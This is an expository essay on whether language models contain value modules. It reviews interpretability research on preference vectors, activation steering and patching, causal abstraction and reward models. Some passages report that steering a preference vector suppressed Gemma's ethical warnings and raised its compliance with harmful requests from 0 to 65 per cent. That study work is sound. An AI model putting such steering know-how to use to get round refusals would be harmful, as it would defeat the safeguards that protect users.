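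The vector also carried over to other personas, such as a mathematician and a slacker. The evil persona's utilities correlated with the assistant's at −0.15, but with the predictions of the probe trained on the assistant at +0.24, so the probe can't simply have been predicting what the assistant would like. However, a correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation. In tests between pairs of other personas, the predictions resembled the preferences of the persona used for training (0.67 on average) more than those of the persona being predicted (0.43).

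Personas trained into a model's weights gave mixed results. A probe trained on the ordinary Llama 3.1 8B beat its baseline for eleven characters that another team had trained into that model. But when Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic persona into Qwen, transfer between that persona and the assistant was close to zero, with correlations of −0.10 and 0.05.

#### Pushing the vector and removing it

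Steering had a large effect on Gemma's choices. The researchers added the vector to the activations at one task's words and subtracted it at the other's. As they varied the steering strength at layer 23 from −6 to +6 per cent of an activation's usual length, the probability that Gemma chose the first task rose from about 1 to about 99 per cent. Steering along a random direction had no effect. Steering with the vector could even make Gemma choose a helpful task while playing Kross.

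An earlier report on the project, *Models have linear representations of what tasks they like*, found a shift of only about 17 percentage points on close choices. It used a vector from layer 31, which is later than the layers where steering worked best in the new study. This may explain much of the difference.

Steering hardly worked on Qwen. The probe was more accurate in Qwen than in Gemma, with a correlation of 0.95 at the best layer, but steering at that layer moved the choice by only about 6 points. Much stronger steering moved it by 5 to 17 points, with no clear trend. This was a pilot on only ten pairs of tasks. Gilg and colleagues suggest that Qwen's design, which sends each token through only some of its components, may weaken this kind of steering. So far, the vector meets all three conditions only in Gemma.

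Even in Gemma, the vector was not necessary for the model to choose as it did. When the researchers ablated it at every token, the model made the same choice in 98 to 99 per cent of pairs. Ablating a random direction changed more choices. The researchers think the choices probably depend on many other directions, although removing any single direction may also be too small a change to affect them.

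The steering results show that the vector can change Gemma's choices, but not that it normally determines them. The ablation results make it doubtful that a particular choice depended on the vector, because the model would usually have chosen the same task without it.

### A verdict that is already on its way out

Some steering results would explain almost nothing. Suppose the model computes the final score for "wrong" as w·h, where w is a fixed vector and h is the activation after the last layer. If we add a·w to h, the score must rise by a times w·w. We could control the verdict perfectly this way without learning how the model reaches it.

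A direction in an earlier layer could have the same defect. If the model has already computed its verdict by that layer, the remaining layers may only put the verdict into words. Citing the direction would then restate the verdict without explaining it.

Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma the same two tasks in both orders, then copied the activation at the end of the prompt from one run into the other. If that activation already contained a choice, the copy should make the model choose as it had in the run the activation came from. Copying at a single layer almost never did this up to layer 24. It did so more than half the time at layers 28 to 34, and almost never from layer 35 onwards. The choice therefore seems to be in place at the end of the prompt by about layer 28, and by layer 35 the model no longer seems to take it from there.

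The copied activation carried information about which task the model preferred and where that task appeared, not just the option's name. In a smaller set of prompts, copying it changed the model's choice about 84 per cent of the time. The figure was still about 75 per cent when the researchers renamed the options from A and B to 1 and 2, but it fell to about 31 per cent when they replaced both tasks with unrelated ones.

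Steering on the tasks' own words worked mainly at layers 17 to 26, before the choice was represented at the end of the prompt. This is good evidence that the preference vector affects an input to the choice. But the vector might still represent a finished rating of each task, so that the model only has to compare the ratings. When a model judges a single act, the verdict may simply be that rating.

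Another experiment by Gilg and colleagues comes closer to moral judgement. They gave Gemma long business requests that contained an ethical problem, such as a finance chief's email tipping off a friend about an unannounced acquisition, and harmless versions of the same requests. Positive steering on the words describing the problem suppressed the model's warning about it. Negative steering on the corresponding words in the harmless versions made the model report nonexistent problems 49 per cent of the time, compared with 2 per cent when they steered an equally long neutral passage instead.

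If the vector only made warnings more or less likely, it should have the same effect wherever in the request the researchers added it. The experiment used only nine scenarios with five runs each, but it suggests that steering changes how the model evaluates a particular passage.

A sharper test would check whether a direction represents morally relevant facts or only the verdict. Suppose a researcher finds a direction for harm, then changes the film case so that the friend is in danger as well as lonely. The verdict should still be "wrong", but the score on the harm direction should rise. Lowering that score by steering should also change the model's answer to "How badly off will the friend be?" but not its answer to "How long was the film?" There would be no reason to expect these results if the direction contained only the verdict.

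### Good and true on one axis

Lu, Song and Wang (2025) also rely mainly on effects on other tasks in *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, where they investigate whether models judge with specialised modules or one shared resource. They had Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct support or oppose statements about values, such as that abortion should be legal. They then used principal component analysis to find the direction along which the model's activations varied most. At layer 28 of 48, this direction accounted for 26 per cent of the variation, and positions along it correlated with the model's answers at 0.89.

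Steering along this direction also changed the model's judgement of whether news headlines were positive or negative. The headline task used different answer letters, and steering also shifted ratings on a 0-to-9 scale, so the direction can't just represent the letter "A". Steering influenced choices between words such as "correct" and "incorrect", but had no clear effect on choices between words such as "apple" and "banana".

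When the model judged simple claims about alphabetical order, scores on this direction correlated at 0.995 with scores on a separate direction for truth. Lu and colleagues therefore called it the *Valence-Assent Axis*, where valence is how good or bad something is and assent is accepting a claim as true. They found a similar axis in all eight models they tested.

The two directions could differ substantially despite the correlation of 0.995. For example, the directions (1, 0) and (0.6, 0.8) are about 53 degrees apart. If the activations in a task are (1, 1), (2, 2) and (3, 3), the scores are 1, 2 and 3 on the first direction and 1.4, 2.8 and 4.2 on the second. These scores correlate perfectly because the activations all lie on one line. The steering results are better evidence that the tasks have something in common.

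Steering also affected the model's written reasoning. When the researchers steered it towards the false claim that "ice" comes before "house" alphabetically, it wrote that I comes before H and then concluded that "ice" comes first. Since the reasoning came before the answer, the axis must do more than select the answer.

However, Lu and colleagues took the axis from the last token of the prompt, which they describe as containing the model's final decision state, and added it to the activations across the whole sequence of tokens. A general signal for "agree" could have affected each step of the reasoning separately. Asking the same moral question in two ways would help to separate agreement from goodness:

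| Question about the film case | Push towards "good" | Push towards "agree" |
|---|---|---|
| Was it wrong to skip the visit? | no | yes |
| Was it all right to skip the visit? | yes | yes |

When the model chose between single words, it had no claim to agree with, which is some evidence that the axis does more than make the model agree. But if the axis turned out to make the model answer "yes" to both questions, it would be odd to call the axis a value module.

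If the axis does represent both goodness and truth, it would still be an odd value module. A component that separates true claims about the alphabet from false ones is not specialised for values, although it could be a module for evaluation in general. Other evidence also suggests that such components are not specific to moral values. Gilg and colleagues found that their preference vector also separated true statements from false ones, and Liga and colleagues found that the components behind moral judgements contribute about as much to judgements of manners and taste.

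Lu and colleagues conclude that their results count against specialised modules. The results do count against a moral module that works independently until the model answers. But several specialised parts could still each assess a case and write the result to a shared axis. The axis alone can't explain why the model condemns skipping the visit for a film but permits it for a rescue, because something else has to give the two stories different scores.

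A model's refusals are not a reliable guide to its judgements either. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025) reports that models represent whether a request is harmful separately from whether they will refuse it. Steering along the preference vector raised Gemma's compliance with harmful requests from 0 to 65 per cent. That increase doesn't show whether Gemma stopped classing the requests as harmful or complied while still classing them as harmful.

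### Undoing a bias that came from fine-tuning

People are more likely to call a side effect intentional if it is harmful than if it is beneficial, even when the person responsible didn't care either way. Psychologists call this the Knobe effect. In *Analysing Moral Bias in Finetuned LLMs through Mechanistic Interpretability*, Raimondi, Dalbagno and Gabbrielli (2025) tested language models for it using 80 short stories, half with harmful side effects and half with beneficial ones. In one, Bill releases a gadget to meet a deadline although he knows it will kill babies. The models rated how intentional the side effect was from 0 to 10.

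The researchers compared pretrained models with their fine-tuned versions, which had been through post-training. They then patched activations from the pretrained version into the fine-tuned one, a layer at a time. The table gives the average rating for harmful side effects minus the average for beneficial ones:

| Model | Pretrained | Fine-tuned | Fine-tuned, patched at the best layer |
|---|---|---|---|
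| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.24 | 1.60 | 0.00 |
| Mistral 7B | 0.06 | 1.67 | 0.00 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 0.51 | 3.83 | 0.03 |

For comparison, 22 human volunteers who read some of the same stories had a gap of 3.15. The gap also appeared after fine-tuning in models with 1 and 2 billion weights, and was largest, at 6.07, in a model with 27 billion. Fine-tuning therefore seems to produce most of the effect, whatever the model's size.

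Raimondi and colleagues also conclude that the bias is in specific middle-to-late layers, but their patching doesn't quite show this. The residual stream at layer 15 contains everything the first 15 layers have passed on, so replacing all of it is the same as running the pretrained model for 15 layers and the fine-tuned model for the rest. This undoes the effects of fine-tuning in all of the first 15 layers, so it can't show which of them mattered. Patching only what a single layer adds to the stream would locate the bias more precisely.

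A model that rated every side effect 5 would also have a gap of zero, so the researchers checked the patched models for damage with four standard tests of knowledge and reasoning. Average accuracy was only 0.2 to 1.5 percentage points lower than in the fine-tuned models. Some individual scores changed more. Mistral's score fell by about 10 points on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common misconceptions, and rose by about 6 on MMLU.

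This study provides good evidence that the bias comes from something fine-tuning changed in the earlier part of the network, which leads the later part to rate harm as more intentional. It doesn't establish what that change is, or whether it concerns harm, blame or just the kind of number that people expect to see.

### Matching a network to an algorithm

Patching can also test a hypothesis about the steps of a computation. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, use the idea of *causal abstraction* to define what it takes for a system to carry out an algorithm. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if we can translate the network's states into the algorithm's variables so that

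translation of (the network after a change) = the algorithm after the translated change,

for every change that the translation covers. If we change the network and translate the result, we must get the same thing as if we had translated the change and made it in the algorithm.

Hypothesis B is that the module subtracts benefit from harm. To test it, a researcher identifies some part of the activations as the benefit, runs the model on the film case, and replaces that part with the corresponding activations from the rescue case. If B is right, the verdict should change to "permissible". The *interchange intervention accuracy* is the share of such swaps in which the network gives the algorithm's answer.

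The benefit may not correspond to any particular neuron, so researchers train an *alignment map*, which expresses the activations in new coordinates, and treat some of those coordinates as representing the benefit. The map is usually a rotation or close to one, because researchers assume that models represent concepts as directions.

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that the test becomes trivial without such a restriction. If the map can be any reversible function, then under fairly weak assumptions any algorithm matches any network. The main assumptions are that different inputs always produce different activations, every answer is reachable from every layer, the algorithm's steps can line up with the network's layers, and the algorithm and network agree on ordinary inputs.

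This is roughly because an unrestricted map can work like a lookup table. Each text produces distinct activations, so the map can have a separate entry for each combination of texts in a swap, and each entry can give an activation that makes the network output the algorithm's answer. The map then does the calculation, and the network contributes little more than a distinct state for each text.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that researchers can learn such maps in practice. They used sentences like "Anna and Ben went to the shop, and Ben gave a bag to", which a model should complete with "Anna". They tried to match an algorithm for this task to language models with random weights, which can't do the task. The most flexible maps reached 100 per cent accuracy. Linear maps came close only in a fully trained model.

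A flexible enough map could therefore confirm Hypothesis B for a model that never subtracts anything. It could equally confirm a rival hypothesis that the model only checks for words to do with rescue, as long as both hypotheses match the model's verdicts. We can always make such a map fit, just as we can always construct a reward that fits a model by taking logarithms of its probabilities.

#### Replies to the triviality result

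Sutter and colleagues acknowledge that their theorem proves only that a perfect map exists. It doesn't show that anyone could learn the map from limited data or that it would work on new inputs.

Geiger and colleagues connect the choice of map with older "triviality arguments" in philosophy, which convinced many people that a physical system doesn't perform a computation merely because its states can be mapped to the computation's states. They think the best way to approach such problems is through generalisation and prediction. For Hypothesis B, researchers could train the map for benefit on stories about promises, then test it on swaps between stories about theft, where a lookup table for promises would be useless.

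Allowing only linear maps is an incomplete solution. *Parasite Features* (2026) shows that some linear maps can link causally unrelated features so that they imitate the variable researchers are looking for. In one task, the gender of a sentence's subject appeared to control whether the verb was singular or plural. Pure rotations are more restrictive, but failed to recover meaningful representations in tasks that needed a more flexible map.

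#### An illusion in patching along a direction

Patching can also give misleading results when the researcher copies only the part of an activation that lies along a particular direction. Makelov and colleagues called such a result an interpretability illusion.

For example, suppose an activation has three entries, (a, b, c), and the score for "wrong" is 2a + 2c. Entry b records whether the story mentions a film, but no later layer uses it. Entry c would affect the score, but it is 0 for every ordinary text. The film case gives (2, 4, 0), for a score of 4, and the rescue case gives (0, 0, 0), for a score of 0.

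If we take a direction halfway between b and c and copy the film case's position along it into the rescue case, the result is (0, 2, 2), because the direction mixes the two entries. The score rises from 0 to 4, the same as in the film case, even though the original difference between the two verdicts came entirely from a, which we didn't change. The two stories differ along this direction because of b, which has no effect on the score, but copying the position also changes c, which does affect the score but which the model doesn't normally use. We could therefore wrongly conclude that this direction is what makes the model condemn the film-goer. Copying b alone would have revealed the mistake, because the score would have stayed at 0.

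Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues replied that even intuitive and desirable explanations can count as illusions under Makelov and colleagues' definition. They also argued that the illusions found in practice resulted from how Makelov and colleagues had trained and evaluated their directions. The first point has some merit, because real networks spread information widely, and a useful direction may well include parts that later layers ignore. But researchers still need to check whether the effect depends on a pathway that ordinary texts never activate.

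The same check matters for steering. Steering Gemma along its preference vector changed nearly every choice, while removing the vector changed almost none. This could happen because steering activates a pathway that is normally idle, or because several pathways normally contribute to the choice. Copying in the whole activation at the end of the prompt from a real run also changed Gemma's choices, and it largely avoids the problem of activating an idle pathway. But it copies everything the model has recorded at that point, so it can't show that the preference vector caused the change.

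## Evidence from systems whose values were put there on purpose

Researchers who patch or steer an ordinary language model cannot check their conclusions against a design, because nobody designed how the model would tell right from wrong. In some other systems, engineers design a part that scores good and bad, or train in a known preference. We then know about the component or its cause before we see any verdicts, and can ask how much this knowledge explains.

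### A module for discomfort

*A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence* (LeCun, 2022) proposes an agent with a literal value module. A perception module estimates the state of the world, a world model predicts how that state will change, and an actor proposes actions. A *cost module* gives each state a number, which LeCun calls its energy and describes as the agent's level of discomfort. The agent acts to keep this number low.

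One part of the cost module, the *critic*, learns to predict future discomfort. The other part, the *intrinsic cost*, is fixed. Engineers write it and later training can't alter it, which LeCun thinks is necessary to stop the agent from drifting towards bad behaviour. It might register damage, an empty battery or the pain of people nearby. Meta AI's *Yann LeCun on a vision to make AI systems learn and reason* (2022) adds violations of hard-coded rules. The intrinsic cost is a weighted sum of separate drives,

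intrinsic cost = u₁ × drive₁ + u₂ × drive₂ + …,

and another module, the configurator, sets the weights u to suit the task.

LeCun's agent chooses actions and does not give verdicts on stories, but we can still give it a promise to keep or break. Suppose a care robot has promised to sit with a sick man. Its drives are other people's distress, with a weight of 2, and its own low battery, with a weight of 1. With invented numbers, the costs of staying and leaving might be:

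| Reason for leaving | Cost of staying | Cost of leaving |
|---|---|---|
| To recharge | 2 × 0 + 3 = 3 | 2 × 4 + 0 = 8 |
| To save a drowning child | 2 × 9 + 3 = 21 | 2 × 4 + 3 = 11 |

The module explains well why the robot keeps its promise when it could leave to recharge but breaks it to save the child. Leaving upsets the man in both situations, which adds 8 to the cost, but it avoids a cost of only 3 when the robot needs to recharge and 18 when the child is in danger. We could also find the module on the blueprint before the robot had done anything, and predict what would happen if we changed it. If the configurator cut the weight on distress to 0.5, leaving to recharge would cost 2 and staying would still cost 3, so the robot would leave. Its behaviour therefore depends on the configurator as well as the drives, even though the drives never change.

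But the example takes the man's distress as given. Something has to work out from the state of the world that a man left alone has a distress of 4, and if we point to the intrinsic cost, we explain only where this happens. The battery drive could simply read a voltmeter, but for distress the engineers would have to write a fixed rule that picks out unhappy people from the perception module's description of the world. If the agent learns its own way of describing the world, they can't know in advance what unhappiness will look like in that description. And if training later changes the description, the rule may start responding to something else.

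A critical essay, *LeCun’s “A Path Towards Autonomous Machine Intelligence” has an unsolved technical alignment problem*, also places the difficulty around this module. It accepts that the design might lead to kind, controllable AI, but only if someone solves a hard technical problem.

#### When the module is running but not deciding

The robot in the example compares costs before it acts, which LeCun calls Mode-2. Mode-2 takes a lot of computation, so he also gives the agent a faster Mode-1, in which a *policy module* maps the perceived state directly to an action without using the cost module or the world model.

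The cost module still runs in Mode-1, computing the energy of the current state and storing it in memory for later learning. Doubling the module's output would not change the action the robot was about to take. But a researcher who recorded the module's activity would see it respond each time the robot acted, and could easily conclude that it was choosing the actions. The same problem arises with information that is readable in a network but unused, though here the readable part really is a value module.

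LeCun suggests training the policy module to copy the actions the agent found by planning. After enough practice, the robot would stay with the sick man without computing the cost of leaving. The cost module would help explain how the robot acquired this habit. But we would have to look at the policy module to explain how the robot decided to stay on a particular afternoon, and that module contains no separate part for distress unless training happened to produce one.

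### The reward model's score

LeCun's agent is a proposal, but developers already use reward models to train chatbots. They show people two answers to the same prompt, ask which is better, and train a network to predict the choices. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the most common kind of reward model gives answers 1 and 2 scores r₁ and r₂ such that

P(answer 1 preferred to answer 2) = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(r₁ − r₂)).

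The probability that people prefer one response to another is the logistic function of the difference between their scores. Suppose the prompt describes the woman who skips the visit to see a film, and the reward model gives "That was wrong" a score of 2.1 and "That was fine" a score of 0.6. The difference is 1.5, so the probability that people prefer "That was wrong" is 1 ÷ (1 + 0.22), or about 0.82. Scores of 102.1 and 100.6 would give the same probability, so a score is meaningful only relative to another score.

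Training reduces the *loss*, which is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the reward model gave to the answer people chose. If they chose "That was wrong", the loss is 0.20. If they chose "That was fine", the loss is 1.70, and training pushes the two scores towards the opposite order.

The scoring usually happens in a small *linear head* that developers add to an existing language model. The head turns the activation h at the last token into a score, w·h, possibly plus a constant, where w is a vector learned in training. Since h might have a few thousand entries, the head adds only a few thousand weights to a model with billions.

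"That was wrong" scored higher because its activation lay further along w. But the language model underneath had already processed the story and connected it with the answer before the head computed the score, so the head is like a direction found after a model has reached its verdict. To explain the score, we would have to find out why the language model produced different activations for the two answers. So if we use the reward model to explain how a chatbot judges promises, we still have to explain how another language model judges answers about promises.

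Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, also say that a single opaque score is hard to interpret. They describe several attempts to improve on it. One design has separate branches for qualities such as factual accuracy, style and creativity. This begins to break the score into parts, although a branch for "harmlessness" might still make a moral judgement that itself needs explaining. Other reward models write a critique of each answer. Readers can examine the critique, but like people's justifications of their trolley judgements, it may not describe what produced the preference.

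#### After training

A chatbot normally answers without its reward model. During training, it writes answers, the reward model scores them, and an algorithm adjusts the chatbot's weights to raise the scores without moving the chatbot too far from where it began. Training approximates the following result, which Christian, Thompson and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining*, use in their analysis:

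new probability of an answer = old probability × e^(β × score) ÷ a constant,

where the constant makes the probabilities add up to 1, and β here sets how much the score counts.

Suppose β is 1, the scores are still 2.1 and 0.6, and these are the only two answers. A chatbot that said "That was wrong" half the time before training should end up saying it 82 per cent of the time. With the same reward model, one that said it 20 per cent of the time should end up at only about 53 per cent, because its odds rise from 0.25 to 0.25 × e^1.5, or 1.12. So even a complete account of the reward model would not tell us what a chatbot will say unless we also knew how it answered before training.

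However, Pan and colleagues point out that developers can also use a reward model while a system is answering, to choose the best of several drafts. If a chatbot writes ten answers and the reward model picks one, the reward model is part of the system and helps produce the verdict. We could test this by replacing the reward model without changing the chatbot.

### Scoring every one-word answer

A reward model is a designed part that researchers can obtain separately, so they can use it to score every possible short answer instead of a few chosen ones. Christian, Kirk and colleagues (2025) did this with ten openly available reward models in *Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens*. Each model ranked near the top of the public leaderboard RewardBench or was the best of its size, and all ten were built from either Google's Gemma or Meta's Llama models.

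The main prompt was "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" The researchers paired it with every token in each model's vocabulary, about 256,000 for Gemma and 128,000 for Llama 3, and sorted the tokens by score. The tokens included word fragments, computer code and emoji.

Two of the reward models came from the same developer, one built on Gemma and the other on Llama. The Gemma model's highest-scoring words included "love", "wonder" and "hope". The Llama model's top word was "freedom", and "opportunity" and "discovery" also scored highly. The lowest-scoring tokens differed even more. They were mostly slurs and words for violence in the Gemma model, and mostly fragments of code in the Llama model.

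Both reward models also gave very low scores to some words for minority groups. In the Llama model, "homosexuals" ranked near the bottom. Christian and colleagues suspect that such words often appear in the answers that people reject as unsafe, so the reward model learns to mark down the words themselves. Presumably nobody wanted this. The developers knew where the module was and what they had built it for, but they could not have worked out from this that it marked down these words.

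#### A good answer or a good thing?

The researchers also asked for the "best" and the "worst" thing ever. The two rankings were not the reverse of each other, as they would be if a reward model scored how good each thing is and flipped the order when asked for the worst. Many tokens scored badly on both prompts, and a few scored well on both, including "depends", "impossible" and "sonder", a recently invented word for the realisation that strangers have lives as complex as one's own.

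This makes sense if the score measures how suitable a token is as an *answer*. "Depends" is a reasonable answer to either question, and a scrap of code is a bad one. The same must be true of moral questions. If a reward model scores "That was wrong" above "That was fine", the difference may reflect the act, but also the tone of the answer or whether such answers usually please people, and a cautious "It depends" could outscore both.

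Common words also tended to score higher, significantly so in all ten models for "best", in eight for "greatest" and in seven for "worst". This might be because positive words are more common in English, so the researchers controlled for how positive each word was. The effect was then significant in only two models for "best" and five for "greatest", but in eight for "worst". How often a word appears in English is irrelevant to whether it names the worst thing in the world, and the effect may come from the underlying language models.

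To compare reward models with people, Christian and colleagues used EloEverything, a website that had about 1.8 million choices by users about which of two things they rank higher. They measured agreement by Kendall's τ, which is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.29 between a reward model and the website's users, and 0.55 between two reward models. If we ignore ties, a reward model and the users put about 64 per cent of pairs in the same order, and two reward models did so for about 78 per cent. Five models ranked "Unconditional love" first and one ranked "Sports bra" first. The users ranked "Universe" first, but its average rank among the models was 320.

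The users probably don't represent humanity, and they saw pictures and answered a vaguer question, so we shouldn't expect close agreement. The disagreement between reward models is harder to excuse, since developers train all of them to stand in for human preferences. So "it contains a model of human values" poorly describes what these modules do.

A full list of scores describes a disposition much better and in great detail, but doesn't explain it. To find out why "love" scores higher than "freedom" in one reward model and lower in another, the researchers had to compare how the two models came about.

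### The same preferences on different foundations

The 2025 results suggested that a reward model's preferences depend partly on the language model it was built from. The 2026 study tested this more directly. It used the same ten reward models with 54 prompts, half asking for something good and half for something bad, and lists of words that psychologists had sorted by theme. It mainly compared *agency*, which covers individual achievement ("success", "skills"), with *communion*, which covers relationships ("love", "friends").

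On the positive prompts, the Llama-based reward models ranked agency words higher than the Gemma-based ones did, and the Gemma-based ones ranked communion words higher. The differences were of medium size, 0.40 to 0.43 standard deviations. Both groups scored communion words highly, so they differed in emphasis. Among the ten best-scoring answers, the Gemma-based models averaged 5 communion words and no agency words, while the Llama-based ones averaged 3.67 communion words and 2.33 agency words.

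The negative prompts check whether a reward model simply scores a word like "success" highly in any context. If it did, it would also score the word highly as the worst thing ever. Instead, the pattern reversed, and the Gemma-based models ranked agency words relatively higher, as we would expect if the difference had to do with value.

The results for moral foundations are weaker on this check. On the positive prompts, the Llama-based models ranked words for authority and fairness higher, and the Gemma-based models ranked words for care, loyalty and sanctity higher. Only the difference for care clearly reversed on the negative prompts. For authority, loyalty and sanctity, the same group of models ranked the words higher whether the prompt asked for the best thing or the worst. This looks more like a tendency to favour certain words than a moral outlook, so it would be a mistake to say that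 the Llama-based models have a stronger "authority module".

#### Holding the preference data fixed

Christian and colleagues then looked at the language models themselves, using Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B. The probabilities these models gave to the words showed the same difference between agency and communion, in both the instruction-tuned and the pretrained-only versions.

They also trained their own reward models from the two instruction-tuned versions, using the same 77,000 human preferences and settings for both. The gap was widest at the start. It narrowed as the Gemma-based model came to score words such as "choice" higher and the Llama-based one came to score words such as "families" higher. About a third of the way through training, the gap stopped narrowing, and some of it remained at the end.

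More data reduced the difference between Gemma and Llama, but with another set of preferences this took roughly 100,000 pairs or more. That was not enough for reward models built on Qwen, which leaned further towards communion than Gemma did. A pair of reward models from another team still showed a large gap after more than 630,000 preferences. That team's method deliberately preserves some of the original language model's abilities, and may have preserved its leanings too.

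Christian and colleagues mention an independent study from the same year, in which Sonia Murthy and others traced how chatbots balance competing values during training. They also found that differences between the original models shrank but did not disappear.

This experiment is a good example of a contrastive explanation that could have failed. Both reward models were trained on the same preferences, so those preferences can't explain why one model prefers "love" and the other "freedom". The reward models started from different language models, and changing the original language model changed the result.

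The explanation is still rough because Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B differ in size, design, vocabulary and training text, and the experiment changed all of these together. The difference was present after pretraining, so the researchers have good reason to look for its cause there, but they can't say which texts or design choices were responsible. They also say that finding out how the values pass from a language model to its reward model will take interpretability tools. Saying that a reward model "inherited its love of freedom from Llama" therefore identifies which earlier model to examine, but by itself doesn't explain why Llama has that leaning.

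### Planting a preference and recovering it

To compare two language models directly, the researchers needed a score for how much more one model favours a word than the other does. The difference between the logarithms of the two probabilities is an obvious choice, and is related to the rewards that we can read off any model's behaviour, but in practice it gives too much weight to differences between tiny probabilities. If one model gives a meaningless token a probability of one in a billion and the other gives it one in a million, the natural logarithms differ by 6.9. If a sensible word rises from 10 to 60 per cent, the logarithms differ by only 1.8, although this change matters far more.

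The researchers therefore multiplied the difference by the average of the two probabilities:

score = ½(p + q) × (ln q − ln p).

The sensible word now scores 0.35 × 1.8, or about 0.63, and the meaningless token scores about 0.000003.

The researchers chose this formula from several candidates by testing them on an "authoritarian" version of Gemma 2 2B, which they had trained to give higher probabilities to ten words from a list of authority's virtues. This formula was the best at recovering those ten words.

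Here the right answer existed independently of the measurement, so the method would have failed if it had ranked other words higher. By contrast, a reward can always be fitted to a single model's behaviour. The test gives us some reason to trust the score when nobody knows the answer in advance. When Llama 3.2 3B and the ordinary Gemma 2 2B were compared on the question about the greatest thing ever, the score put "Freedom" at Llama's end of the list and "Love" almost at Gemma's end, next to a formatting symbol. In all 21 comparisons between Llama 3 and Gemma 2 models, ranging from 1 to 70 billion weights, "Freedom" scored further towards Llama than "Love" did. These comparisons reuse the same few models and one prompt, so they are not 21 independent confirmations.

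But "authoritarian" overstates what the researchers trained into Gemma. They made ten words more likely and then recovered ten words that had become more likely. A person with authoritarian values would also judge disobedience harshly and excuse more when someone was following orders from above. To test whether the altered Gemma had anything like these values, we could ask it about a soldier who refuses an order or a pupil who corrects a teacher, without using any of the ten words. If its verdicts had become stricter, it would be reasonable to say that training had given it a value. If it only used the ten words more often, it would be misleading to say it has authoritarian values, because only its vocabulary would have changed.

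The score is also computed entirely from the model's outputs, so it can identify what changed but not where in the network, even though we know exactly what caused the change.

### Training history as an explanation

Someone who says that a chatbot condemns cruelty "because its developers trained it to" may mean only that its training, whatever it was, left it condemning cruelty. If our only evidence for this is that the chatbot condemns cruelty, we have replaced the term "value module" with "training" without explaining the chatbot's judgement.

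But they may also mean something definite, for example that the developers used 5,000 pairs of answers in which the better one condemned a cruel act. This explanation passes the test of independent identification, since we can read the pairs without asking the chatbot for a verdict. It also passes the test of difference-making if another copy, trained in the same way but without those pairs, condemns cruelty less. The explanation could turn out to be false, because the copy might have learned to condemn cruelty just as strongly from ordinary text in pretraining.

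A natural objection is that this explains how the chatbot got its values but not how it reaches a verdict. All the influence of training on a verdict passes through the weights. If we copied the weights into a network that had never been through any training, it would give the same verdicts with the same probabilities. In the terms used for morphine and dormitivity, the weights screen off the history:

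P("wrong" given the weights and the history) = P("wrong" given the weights).

This is right about the mechanism, but it doesn't show that the history is irrelevant. Suppose a nurse gave Laura the morphine. Once we know how much morphine is in Laura's blood, learning about the nurse doesn't change the probability that Laura will fall asleep. The nurse's action is still a cause, and for Laura's family it may be the most important one. Unlike dormitivity, it is a separate, earlier event, so citing it does not count the morphine twice.

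Some questions about a system are better answered by its history than by its current workings. Suppose the switch by a flat's front door turns on the bathroom fan. Someone pressing the switch explains why the fan started, but the switch controls the fan and not the hall light because an electrician connected it that way. Similarly, if one chatbot condemns white lies and another permits them, a difference in their training may explain this better than a comparison of billions of weights.

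Knowing how an AI system was trained can also help us judge whether it is likely to contain a value module, which its behaviour alone may not reveal. LeCun lists four ways to give an agent its behaviour. Engineers can program a response to particular conditions, write an objective for the agent to pursue, train it to copy an expert, or have it infer the expert's objective. The resulting agents might behave alike for a long time, even though an agent that plans with an objective must contain something that scores outcomes and one that copies an expert's actions need not.

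The objection is much stronger when the question is why the same chatbot gave two different verdicts. The same model calls it "wrong" to skip the visit for the film and "permissible" to skip it for the rescue, so its training history is the same in both cases and can't by itself explain the contrast. A defender of the training-history explanation can reply that the training data contained the contrast too, because people preferred answers that condemned breaking promises for amusement and answers that excused breaking them in an emergency. If the data did contain such examples, they are part of the explanation.

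A description that only restates a model's judgements becomes less useful as the cases move away from the training data. Two models trained on the same stories about promises might agree about all of them, even though one weighs harm against benefit and the other relies on the word "rescue". If a user then describes a woman who breaks her promise to a sick friend to rescue a handbag from the last day of a sale, the first model would answer "wrong" and the second "permissible". Their judgements of the training stories would not have shown us which model was which.
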